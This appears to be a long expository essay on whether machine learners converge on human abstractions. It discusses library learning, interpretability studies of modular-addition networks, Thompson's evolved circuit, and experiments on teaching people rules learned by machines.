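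Another possibility is a new language designed for models. Slashdot mentions experiments that try to minimise a program's token count without regard for human readers. It also reports that Andrea Griffiths of GitHub had seen attempts at "AI-first" languages but none with meaningful adoption. Even a language designed only to save tokens would probably include abstractions, because giving a repeated pattern a short name is one of the main ways to save tokens.

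A new language would also begin with almost no training code. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) describes this shortage in existing languages. CodeNet, a large collection of programs, has 3.2 million samples in Python but only 10,800 in Julia, and models have been trained on hardly any code in Ballerina, a language for cloud services. A fair test would be to translate the same programs into Python, machine code and the new language, train identical models on each version, and compare how many problems they solve with equal compute.

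### Repairing and checking one part

Abstractions also make programs easier to repair. Suppose a program uses a faulty 12-instruction pattern in 40 places. If the pattern is a function, one correction fixes them all. Otherwise, a machine has to find all 40 copies, which may not be identical. In a binary, inserting an instruction also moves the code after it, so jumps elsewhere in the program may need new addresses. Cass suggests that programmers could change the prompt and generate the program again. This avoids the repair, but someone has to test the whole program, including the parts that used to work.

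Checking a program in parts can save much work. A program that makes ten yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2^10, or 1,024, possible paths. If it is split into two functions that make five decisions each, each function has 32 paths, so there are only 64 to check. This only works if a specification of the first function covers everything the second relies on. A faster machine can check more paths, but without such divisions each additional decision doubles the number of paths to check.

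### Saving patterns for later puzzles

A library can also prepare a learner for tasks it has not yet seen. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) studied how people build such libraries while solving puzzles about black-and-white patterns on a 10 by 10 grid. Participants started with six shapes, such as a diagonal line, and seven operations, such as reflecting a pattern or adding two together. They could save any pattern they made as a "helper" for later puzzles. These helpers had no parameters, so they were simpler than most programming abstractions.

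The team recruited 60 people and gave half of them 14 puzzles in which each pattern built on an earlier one. The other half solved 16 puzzles, arranged in four groups of four. Every pattern in a group contained the same hidden component, combined with basic shapes in one of four fixed ways. Saving the finished patterns helped little with these puzzles, but anyone who saved the component could reuse it throughout the group.

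Hernandez Cano and colleagues score a library by multiplying the size of each helper by the number of solutions that use it, then adding the results. Retrospective compression, the approach DreamCoder takes, counts only past solutions. Prospective compression also counts solutions the learner expects to need. Suppose helper A has size 4 and appears in three past solutions, while helper B has size 5 and appears in one. Retrospectively, A scores 12 and B scores 5. If the learner expects to use B in three more solutions and A in none, B's prospective score is 20 and A's is still 12, so B is the better choice.

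Participants completed 92% of the puzzles in the first experiment and 82% in the second. They took about four steps per puzzle, compared with about nine for solutions that used only the original shapes and operations. An exhaustive search without a library ran out of its computing budget on the seventh puzzle of the first experiment and the ninth of the second.

The team also tested two learners based on GPT-5.2, one of which could see its earlier puzzles. Both completed the two sequences but built smaller libraries than people did. Their helpers tended to be standard geometric shapes and scored lower than people's in both experiments. Retrospective compression came close to the best possible score in the first experiment, as people did, but scored lower than people in the second.

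Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers by anticipating future puzzles. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the team did not compare people with a learner built to predict future puzzles. The successful library also combined the helpers that participants saved most often, which filters out individual mistakes, so it did not belong to any one person. The main text reports results for 30 people in each experiment, but an appendix lists 26 and 25 as the numbers analyzed. The team ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting and told it in the prompt that helpers would carry over, but did not ask it to prepare for later puzzles.

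A powerful enough search could solve each of these puzzles separately, so the helpers are not strictly necessary. But they save work for any learner that is likely to face related puzzles, even if its memory is unlike a human's. Choosing the helpers is difficult for machines too. The team proved that finding the best single helper is NP-complete even for very simple programs, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

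## Whether independent learners would arrive at human abstractions

If machines benefit from abstractions, it matters whether theirs would be the same as ours. DreamCoder arrived at `map` and `fold` without seeing a human program, and a self-play generator with random initial weights began to write programs for Fibonacci numbers. These results fit a general argument for convergence:

1. The structure of a set of problems determines which abstractions are best for solving them.
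2. People have already found many of the best abstractions for the problems they have studied.
3. A capable learner that faces the same problems will therefore find the same abstractions.

Every non-empty list has a first item and a remainder, so any learner that processes many lists should benefit from something like `fold`. If human abstractions generally follow from the structure of problems in this way, systems that learn without human code will mostly rediscover what programmers already know, and new abstractions will come mainly from problems that people have not studied.

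### Three definitions of computability

In the 1930s, logicians needed an exact definition of what a person can calculate by following rules, and three appeared within a few years. Alonzo Church proposed the lambda calculus, a language that contains only variables, functions and function calls. Kurt Gödel proposed the general recursive functions, which are defined by equations. Alan Turing proposed the Turing machine. The three definitions look quite different, but they allow exactly the same calculations.

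In *Propositions as Types*, Wadler (2015) argues that when the same system arises in two different contexts, people have discovered it and not merely devised it. But the three definitions of computability, by Church, Gödel and Turing, were not fully independent. Gödel was visiting Princeton, where Church worked, and didn't accept Church's definition. Church offered to prove that the lambda calculus would cover any alternative Gödel proposed. When Church and his students showed that Gödel's alternative was equivalent, Gödel began to doubt his own definition. Turing reached his independently in Cambridge, and his analysis of how a person calculates with pencil and paper finally convinced Gödel.

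A more serious problem is that the three definitions, like Turing-complete languages in general, are equivalent only in what they can compute. The lambda calculus is built almost entirely from functions, while a Turing machine has none, so learners that started from these two systems could organise their programs very differently.

Wadler's other examples are closer to the question because their structures also match. In 1935, Gerhard Gentzen published natural deduction, a set of rules for logical proofs. Church separately developed a version of the lambda calculus with types, which restrict what a function can accept. In 1969, William Howard pointed out that the two systems correspond rule for rule. A proof of "A and B" corresponds to a pair of values, and a proof that A implies B corresponds to a function from A to B. The proof that "B and A" implies "A and B" is therefore a program that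 swaps the two items in a pair. The logician Hindley and the computer scientist Milner also arrived separately at the same type system, as did the logician Girard and the computer scientist Reynolds with another.

Wadler finds it hard to imagine aliens who don't know the fundamentals of logic, so he expects them to recognise the lambda calculus, though not the language C. That is plausible, but everyone in his examples had learned from the same tradition of formal logic. The correspondence between logic and computation also holds for many logics, each matching a different kind of computation. In linear logic, for instance, a proof must use each assumption exactly once, which would suit a learner that needed a lot of time or memory to copy data. Even if people discovered all these systems, another learner might have reason to use a different one than people do.

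### The same six programs at two prices

A small thought experiment shows how costs can matter. Suppose two learners, A and B, have written the same six programs in the list language:

```
reverse, tail, reverse
tail, reverse, tail, reverse
sort, reverse
tail, sort, reverse
sort, reverse, tail, reverse
tail, sort, reverse, tail, reverse
```

Each learner can add one function to its library and chooses the one that minimizes the total number of symbols in the definition and the six programs. A writes every primitive as one symbol. B's machine has no sorting instruction, so B needs five symbols each time it uses `sort`. Both learners write a call to a new function as one symbol.

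One candidate is `droplast`, which stands for `reverse, tail, reverse`. Another is `sortdown`, which stands for `sort, reverse` and puts a list in descending order. Each appears in four of the programs. They overlap in the last two programs because both include the same `reverse`.

| Library | Total cost for A | Total cost for B |
|---|---|---|
| No new function | 21 | 37 |
| `droplast` | 16 | 32 |
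| `sortdown` | 19 | 23 |

A should add `droplast` and B should add `sortdown`. In the fifth program, A saves two symbols by writing `sort, droplast` and only one by writing `sortdown, tail, reverse`. B saves two symbols with `droplast` but five with `sortdown`, because it no longer has to write out `sort`. B would choose `sortdown` whenever `sort` took more than two symbols to write, so the difference in length between A's `sort` and B's doesn't have to be this large.

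The limit of one function also matters. If each learner kept both functions, A's total would still be 16 and B's would fall to 22, so neither would do worse. Learners with room for large libraries may therefore have more in common than A and B do.

Still, A and B wrote the same programs for the same tasks, so the structure of the problems can't by itself determine the best library. The convergence argument also requires that roughly the same things be easy for people and for the other learner.

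### Adding by rotation

Small neural networks provide a test, because researchers can train many of them on one task and work out what each has learned. A common task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 6 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, showing it 30% of the possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after around 10,000 passes through the data it began to answer the others correctly. The team examined its weights and found that it was adding by rotation.

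On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. For the right answer, that angle is zero, which gives the highest score, 1.

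With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer that is off by one would still score 0.998. The network solves this by using five dials that turn at different speeds. Adding 1 to a number moves it by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places out of 113, depending on the dial. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. If all five dials count equally, 17 scores 5, while 18 scores

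0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97

Mathematicians call waves of this kind Fourier components. When Nanda and colleagues removed the network's five frequencies, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

The network had seen only sums and their answers, never this method, which is good evidence that a task can lead a learner to known mathematics. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) offers a theoretical reason to expect this, arguing that a wide enough network with one hidden layer will learn every frequency, with each neuron specialising in one.

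### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that similar networks can add in another way. The paper calls Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and the new method the pizza, because the new method works inside the circle instead of around its edge.

To add 8 and 6, a pizza network takes the point halfway between their positions at 240 and 180 degrees, which is 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 8 and 2, because the halfway point is then the centre of the circle and has no direction. Using several dials helps, since numbers that are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another.

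The clock has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza needs only averages and absolute values. A transformer can do the multiplication with a component called attention. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it treated all inputs alike, the network they examined used the pizza. With ordinary attention, a similar network used the clock. They also varied the strength of the attention gradually and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. So the network's design determined which method was easier to implement, much as the penalty for using `sort` determined which library was better.

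In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that both methods are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 can't be split up this way, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on one dial, and the groups from different dials together single out the right answer. The number of dials grew with the logarithm of the modulus in clock networks, pizza networks and a simpler kind of network.

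Both teams can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. Similarly, merge sort and other algorithms can take different steps and still all use divide-and-conquer. But a general enough description will fit almost any two methods. At the most general level, all correct programs for a task match because they give the same answers. Anyone who claims that learners converge therefore needs to specify what the learners converge on. For this question, the relevant level is the one at which a programmer would write a reusable function.

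### What researchers can recognise

The evidence for convergence is also biased, because people recognise familiar methods much more easily than unfamiliar ones. Zhong and colleagues concentrated on networks that arranged numbers in circles, but only 34% of their one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers passed the test for circularity. The test was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular, but others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The team left a detailed analysis of these for later.

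Even a familiar method can be hard to recognise. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) studied a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on this task seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen reordered the numbers by writing each one as a power of 3 and sorting by exponent. This is possible because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and it turns multiplication into adding exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113.

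When Nguyen arranged the numbers by exponent, 496 of the network's 512 neurons each responded almost entirely to a single frequency, whereas none did in the usual order. The network was adding exponents by rotation, and it had looked disordered because researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Nguyen reports the same mechanism with ten different primes and in about 80% of the networks trained modulo 113 from different random starts.

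This result is evidence for convergence, since a network that looked strange turned out to use known mathematics. It also suggests that researchers could easily miss an unknown method. Nguyen could try ordering the numbers by exponent because mathematicians already knew about exponents. If a network used a structure that nobody had described, researchers would not know how to rearrange the data to reveal it.

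A good fit to a known formula can mislead too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock's formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial data generated by the pizza's formula. Someone who tested only for the clock might therefore mistake the pizza for it.

The choice of tasks adds to the bias, as it did with DreamCoder's introductory exercises. Researchers use modular arithmetic because they understand it well enough to check a network's method, so they look for convergence where it is most likely.

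### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models not trained specifically for arithmetic use rotation to add. The models represent a number by its size and by its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The straight line for size and the circles for the cycles together form a kind of helix.

To add 37 and 25, such a model can add their positions on each dial. On the dial that repeats every 10, 7 plus 5 is 12, which wraps around to 2, the last digit of the answer. On the dial that repeats every 100, 37 plus 25 is 62.

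Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models used the helix. They gave a model one sum, replaced its internal representation of one number with a helix for a different number, and measured how far the model's output moved towards the new answer. For addition, the helix had an average effect of 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own representation of the new number and 6.13 for a general-purpose statistical summary. The helix also had an effect on five other tasks, but on three of them, including multiplying by 1.5, the summary had a larger effect.

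Language models are not very independent learners, though. They learn from text in which people write numbers in base 10, which probably explains the dials that repeat every 10 and every 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark also chose the period of 100 partly because they assumed base 10. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) adds that models can represent numbers similarly and still differ in how those representations work. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether Fourier patterns appeared depended on how the text was divided into tokens.

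None of these methods is yet a programming abstraction. A modular-addition network does one job, so its method is a solution to a single problem. The network repeats the same calculation for each frequency, and a programmer could write that calculation as a function with the frequency as its parameter. But the network has a separate copy for each frequency and can't call the calculation from another task. The helix comes closer because a model uses it in several tasks, but it has no name and other programs can't call it.

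Most of the mathematics was also known already, including rotations, Fourier components and the formula for adding angles. Zhong and colleagues say the pizza algorithm had not been described before, which makes it the best candidate for something new. In Boden's terms it is combinational, because it combines two familiar operations, taking a midpoint and doubling an angle.

### Crisp but alien concepts

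Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, has suggested that learners' abstractions may match human ones only temporarily. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes this conjecture, and Olah confirmed its accuracy in a comment.

Very simple models are easy to understand. Olah thinks somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. More capable models have clearer concepts. For example, he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expects this trend to continue until models reach about human level, after which their concepts will still be clear but increasingly "alien".

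When asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, would fall on this scale, Olah said he could only speculate, but that it seemed bound to have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could understand them with enough effort. He therefore seems to use "alien" to mean useful but increasingly hard to learn.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Daniel Filan, in a later comment on evhub's post, objected that image classifiers only appear to use human-like concepts, since researchers didn't know how the networks constructed them. Comparing image classifiers also can't show what happens above human level. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, gives some evidence of convergence. According to Nanda and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero picked up many human chess concepts early in training and then reinvented human opening theory. But finding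 human concepts in a program doesn't rule out other concepts that nobody looked for.

### Natural abstractions and Platonic representations

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, predicts more lasting agreement. Most details of a system make no difference to anything far from it. For example, predicting how hard a gas will push on a piston requires knowing its pressure, not the position of every molecule. A few summaries like pressure contain nearly all the information that matters at a distance, so, according to the hypothesis, many kinds of learner will come to use them.

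Modular addition offers an indirect and very small test. Clock and pizza networks both summarize each number as its position on several dials, but they combine the positions differently. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. The networks that did not arrange numbers in circles are evidence against it, unless further analysis shows that they contain the same information in another form. Even if two learners keep the same information, they may write different functions to process it.

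The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as neural networks get larger, their internal representations become more alike, even when one network handles images and another handles text. The proposed reason is that they are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

Recent tests support only part of this. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to agreement, so Gröger and colleagues compared the scores with those from shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction. Larger models did increasingly agree on which items were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, two models might both place "dog" next to "wolf"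 but disagree about how close they are.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers disagree about the hypothesis partly because they use different criteria for alignment. Models can meet one criterion and fail another. The paper also reports that how researchers train models affects which criteria the models meet consistently across runs.

Agreement between models about which pieces of code are similar would be weak evidence that they share programming abstractions. Two models could both treat `map` and `filter` as closely related but divide the same program into different functions. Models trained on human-made images and text may also agree because of what people chose to photograph and write about.

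A better test would compare the libraries themselves. Researchers could give several library-learning systems the same tasks but different primitives and rules for scoring programs, then measure how easily each system's functions can be defined using another's library. Some tasks should come from areas where people have not yet developed abstractions. If the libraries were still similar, the structure of the problems would be the best explanation.

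## What it means to understand a discovered program

If a system's library differed from anything people had written, programmers would want to understand its functions before relying on them. Understanding a program includes being able to follow each step, predict the output for a new input, modify the program correctly, and explain why it works.

Massalin's four-instruction sign function shows that someone can predict a program's output without being able to predict the effect of changing it. Anyone with the processor's manual can follow the program for 7 and get 1. After a few more inputs, they will probably guess that it returns the sign of a number, and they can then predict any output without working through the instructions. But the third instruction computes a number that the program never uses, so they might delete it to save time. The shortened program still returns −1 for −5 and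 0 for 0, but it returns 0 for 7. To foresee this, a programmer has to know that the deleted instruction was there to set the carry.

Someone can also explain a program without having the other abilities. A lecturer may know why merge sort works but not what a particular 2,000-line implementation does with an empty list. Conversely, Real and colleagues could read every line of AutoML-Zero's strange learning-rate rule but did not know why evolution kept producing it. An explanation is especially useful for further discovery. People could already run and read the program FunSearch found for admissible sets, but the largest improvement came after they recognised the symmetry in it.

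### A circuit that told two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the classic case of a machine-made design that works but is hard to explain. Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

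The evolved circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock. One cycle lasts 1 millisecond for one tone and 0.1 milliseconds for the other, while each cell passes on a signal in under 5 nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure time with parts that respond at least 20,000 times faster than the tones cycle. Thompson started with 50 random chip configurations of 1,800 bits each, tested every candidate on the real chip for five seconds, and bred the better ones for 5,000 generations. This took two to three weeks and produced a circuit that appeared to work perfectly.

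To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and kept each change that left performance intact. Only 32 cells were necessary, and a few of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Fixing one of these few severely damaged performance, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

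The circuit also depended on conditions not shown in its wiring diagram. It worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but it began to make errors when a light bulb heated the chip to 43°C. When Thompson loaded the same settings into another region of the chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7%. Further evolution restored perfect performance there within 100 generations.

Later tests showed that the output changes only when the input drops from high to low, and that it settles within 200 nanoseconds. By then, the circuit has somehow registered whether the input was high for 50 microseconds or 500. But all its feedback loops stop changing within the first 20 nanoseconds of each high period, and its power consumption falls to the resting level. Researchers ruled out hidden signals circulating in the loops and the chip heating itself. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate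 chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon.

They did explain much of the rest. They worked out how the circuit turns that small difference into a steady output, and found that the unconnected cells matter because they lie on or beside wires whose delays have to be just right. They also knew that the circuit resets during every high period, so they could predict that a fault was unlikely to build up over months of use, even without knowing how the circuit stores the length of a pulse.

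Software is easier to study than Thompson's circuit in one respect, because a programming language defines what each instruction does and a patient reader can follow every step, whereas his wiring diagram omitted some of the physics the circuit relied on. The circuit also solves one problem and is a poor candidate for an abstraction, since it performs worse even on another chip of the same model.

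Thompson attributed the difficulty of explaining his circuit to the absence of the abstractions human designers use. Designers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels so that they don't have to consider every piece of metal and silicon at once. Evolution selects circuits only by their results, so evolved circuits need not obey these restrictions. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, though he conceded that a genius designer might prove him wrong. If he was right, some engineering abstractions exist partly for the designer's benefit and make the product less efficient. This gives some support to the view that machines could do without them, at least in a design as small as 100 cells.

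### Michie's three criteria

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues set out to measure whether people understand what a machine has learned. They used three criteria that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, proposed in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned as symbols, such as rules or code. An ultra-strong learner teaches its result to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

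*Learning to Play* (2026) classifies AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go champion, as a weak learner because it plays superbly but offers no account of what it knows. Systems that write programs can easily meet the strong criterion, since a program already consists of symbols. The self-play generator's Fibonacci program, `,[[.C>.C>]`, would meet it, but the criterion guarantees little more than the ability to follow a program's steps.

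*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says the ultra-strong criterion "turns explanation into an empirical question". It adds that different scientists may need different explanations, so a successful test applies to people like those who took it. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) notes that Michie considered only communication from the machine to the person. A system could therefore be ultra-strong without being able to answer a reader's question.

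### Grandparents disguised as chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues measure comprehension by having people study a program briefly and then answer questions about new cases. The score depends on how many they get right.

In one experiment, 43 cognitive science students who knew the logic programming language Prolog saw facts about a fictitious branch of chemistry and a few test results. From these, a person or a machine could work out what "exothermic" meant there. The answer was the grandparent relation with all the names changed. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had learned the correct rules from the same results.

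One group of 22 students tried to find the rules themselves and answered seven questions. They then studied Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task before seeing Metagol's rules. Only one student in the first group wrote the correct rules, and the team left that student out of the scores. The rest of the first group averaged 1.76 out of 7 using the examples and 5.24 using Metagol's rules. The second group averaged 4.33 using Metagol's rules.

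The fairest comparison is between 1.76 and 4.33, because the students who scored 5.24 had already practised on similar questions. The difference of 2.57 points is about 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Including the excluded student, who had a perfect score, would raise the 1.76 average only to about 2.0. But five of the seven questions asked whether a relation was true, so guessing on those would earn 2.5 points on average. Many students in the group that averaged 1.76 presumably left questions unanswered, so part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to answer.

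Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The experiment shows that people can use a rule they failed to find. But every student already knew what a grandparent was, so it provides little evidence about whether they could have learned a concept that was new to everyone.

Their other experiment looked at what makes rules easier to understand. It tested 78 students on four family relations, each called `p` instead of its usual name. In some versions, the rules also used an extra relation, `p1`, meaning "parent", so a grandparent was a `p1` of a `p1`.

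Students who could say what `p` meant answered more of the seven questions correctly:

| Relation | Average score with correct name | Average score with incorrect name | Students who named it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 | 32 |

Finding the name may not have caused the higher scores. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that working out the answers could have helped students find the name, and asking students to name the relation first did not improve their answers. But students did understand rules about "mother" and "father" better than the same rules with meaningless labels. This supports giving readable names to machine-made functions, as LILO does.

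The extra relation helped students less than its effect on length would suggest. It cuts the definition of a great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but even there, it improved scores only when the other names were meaningless and students had not first been asked to name the relation. The gain was about 1.6 points and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09). Students found "ancestor" the hardest, although it takes only four rules in either version, one or two of which refer to "ancestor" itself. A library that minimises description length therefore may not be the easiest for people to understand.

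### When an explanation makes people worse

Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people to win at noughts and crosses using rules that a program called MIPlain had learned. Three trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. The team then disguised the game as one about capturing islands and resources.

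Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service and analysed 58 whose initial scores were near the average. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on others, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone saw which moves were correct, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules.

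The rules depend on counting pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. A player can win in two moves by making two pairs at once while leaving the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one pair. To win in three moves, the player first makes a single pair, which the opponent must block, and then makes two pairs.

The explanations helped with positions that players could win in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference to wins in one. For wins in three moves, they made people perform worse (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues treated any result with p below 0.05 as significant, but only the harm would meet a stricter threshold of about 0.017, which allows for testing three kinds of position. A second trial with students doesn't settle the matter, because the team could analyse only nine of them.

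To explain the pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window", two conditions that an explanation has to meet to be helpful. One is that the rules must not be too complicated to learn. The team assumes that people learn by searching through possible sets of rules, and that they can manage a search space no larger than

B = m^n × p^((1+j)n)

The size of the search space depends on the number of rules a person can take in, the number of templates for a rule, the number of basic relations, and the maximum number of conditions in a rule. The game has four templates, two basic relations and up to two conditions per rule, so each additional rule multiplies the search space by 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities and four give about a million. The strategy for winning in three moves needs seven rules, which give about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of this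 strategy, and that using only that part worked less well than relying on their own judgement.

The other condition is that applying the rules takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. Ai and colleagues estimate effort by adding up the symbols a person has to keep track of. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for each of its nine cells and one for the board as a whole. Counting pairs saves effort for a win in two moves because the player doesn't have to imagine every reply. For a win in one move, the explanation amounts to "make the move that wins", which saves no effort.

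The cognitive window fits these results, but the experiment was not an independent test of it, because the team used participants' written descriptions of their strategies in the same experiment to estimate that people could take in two rules, or four for students. A more convincing test would be to fix these numbers in advance and predict which explanations will help in a different game.

The idea goes back to Michie's "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes as the class of programs that suit human understanding because they balance the demands of memory and calculation. A table of the best move in every chess position falls outside this window because nobody could memorise it, even though using it would take no calculation. So does the instruction to examine every possible continuation, which is easy to remember but impossible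 to carry out by hand.

Teaching could widen the range of programs people can understand. Ai and colleagues suggest breaking a complicated strategy into smaller goals and teaching the simplest first. Someone who has practised making two pairs could then treat that as a single step when learning to win in three moves, much as a program calls a library function.

Generating more explanations may not be enough. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports in its full title that explanations written by language models "do not yet suffice for teaching humans active learning strategy". Code is a harder case than the rules in these experiments because programs can be much longer, like the Brainfuck program Claude Opus 4.6 generated to add two integers.

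Participants in the tests by Muggleton and Ai were also never asked to modify anything. Researchers could test programmers' comprehension by having them make a specific change to a machine-written function, then running hidden tests on the result. As the sign function shows, someone can predict every output correctly and still break the program while editing it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

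The machine-learned rules in these tests described things people already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess knowledge that people might lack. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and that one player can pass to another.

AlphaZero contains no readable list of concepts, so the team searched for them in the network's internal activity. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose with sequences it considered and rejected.

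The network represents every position as a long list of numbers. The team looked for a set of weights that gave the chosen sequence a higher total than the rejected ones at each step. Suppose at one step the lists were (3, 1, 4) for the chosen sequence and (1, 1, 6) for a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would work because they give totals of 3 and 1. To keep concepts simple, the team minimised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which leaves most of them at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the chosen sequence had to have the lower total.

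Many candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on other positions of the same kind. Before training, this student network had to choose the same move as its teacher less than 20% of the time, so that it had something to learn. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

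To test the remaining candidates for novelty, the team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both tests. But passing shows only that a concept was poorly represented in that sample of human games. A player could still have known the idea and rarely used it, or described it in a book.

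Schut and colleagues then turned the concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples, and then tried again. In one example, most players would capture on the kingside, one half of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen so it can regroup its pieces on the queenside, the other half. All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

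This is the best evidence so far that people can learn something from a machine that had no human games to learn from. But it comes from only four players, and the study had no control group. The grandmasters might have improved through practice, or by getting used to AlphaZero's general style without learning a particular concept. The test with student networks used random positions as a control, and a second group of grandmasters could have studied random AlphaZero positions for the same purpose. The players were also exceptionally skilled, so the result may not apply to anyone else.

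The study measured how well the players could predict AlphaZero's moves. They learned from examples, without a definition they could write down and check. A programmer who learned a machine's habits this way might recognise when to use an abstraction but be unable to implement it.

### Whether an abstraction could be beyond any human

Some useful abstractions may be impossible for people to understand. The argument is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, while nothing limits how many interacting parts a useful abstraction can have.

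The conclusion doesn't follow, because people rarely have to hold an abstraction in mind all at once. They can write things down, name groups of parts and learn them one at a time. They can also use a function without knowing how it works, as most programmers do when they call a sorting routine. They need to understand what the function does, and a proof could assure them that it works as described. An abstraction might plausibly be beyond human understanding only if a description of what it does also had too many parts and couldn't be broken down.

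Claims that nobody can understand a program also run together three different situations.

A program may be *not yet explained*. The network that multiplies modulo 113 looked disordered until Nguyen arranged the numbers by exponent. Thompson's circuit probably belongs in this category too, since a better way to measure charge inside the chip might reveal how the circuit stores the length of a pulse. DiscoRL's unnamed predictions may be another case, because nobody has turned them into readable code. Finding an explanation shows that a program belonged in this category, but years of failing to find one don't show that none exists.

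A program may be *too long to survey*, meaning that people could follow any part of it but nobody could read it all. Opus's Brainfuck program is nearly that long, but reading the Python generator that produced it is a much easier way to understand it. Length therefore depends on how a program is described. No general method can find the shortest description of every program, so researchers usually can't rule out a shorter explanation.

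An abstraction is *impossible to grasp* if no amount of explanation or teaching would enable anyone to understand it. None of the systems covered so far has produced a clear example. Ai and colleagues call it an open question how anyone could test for this.

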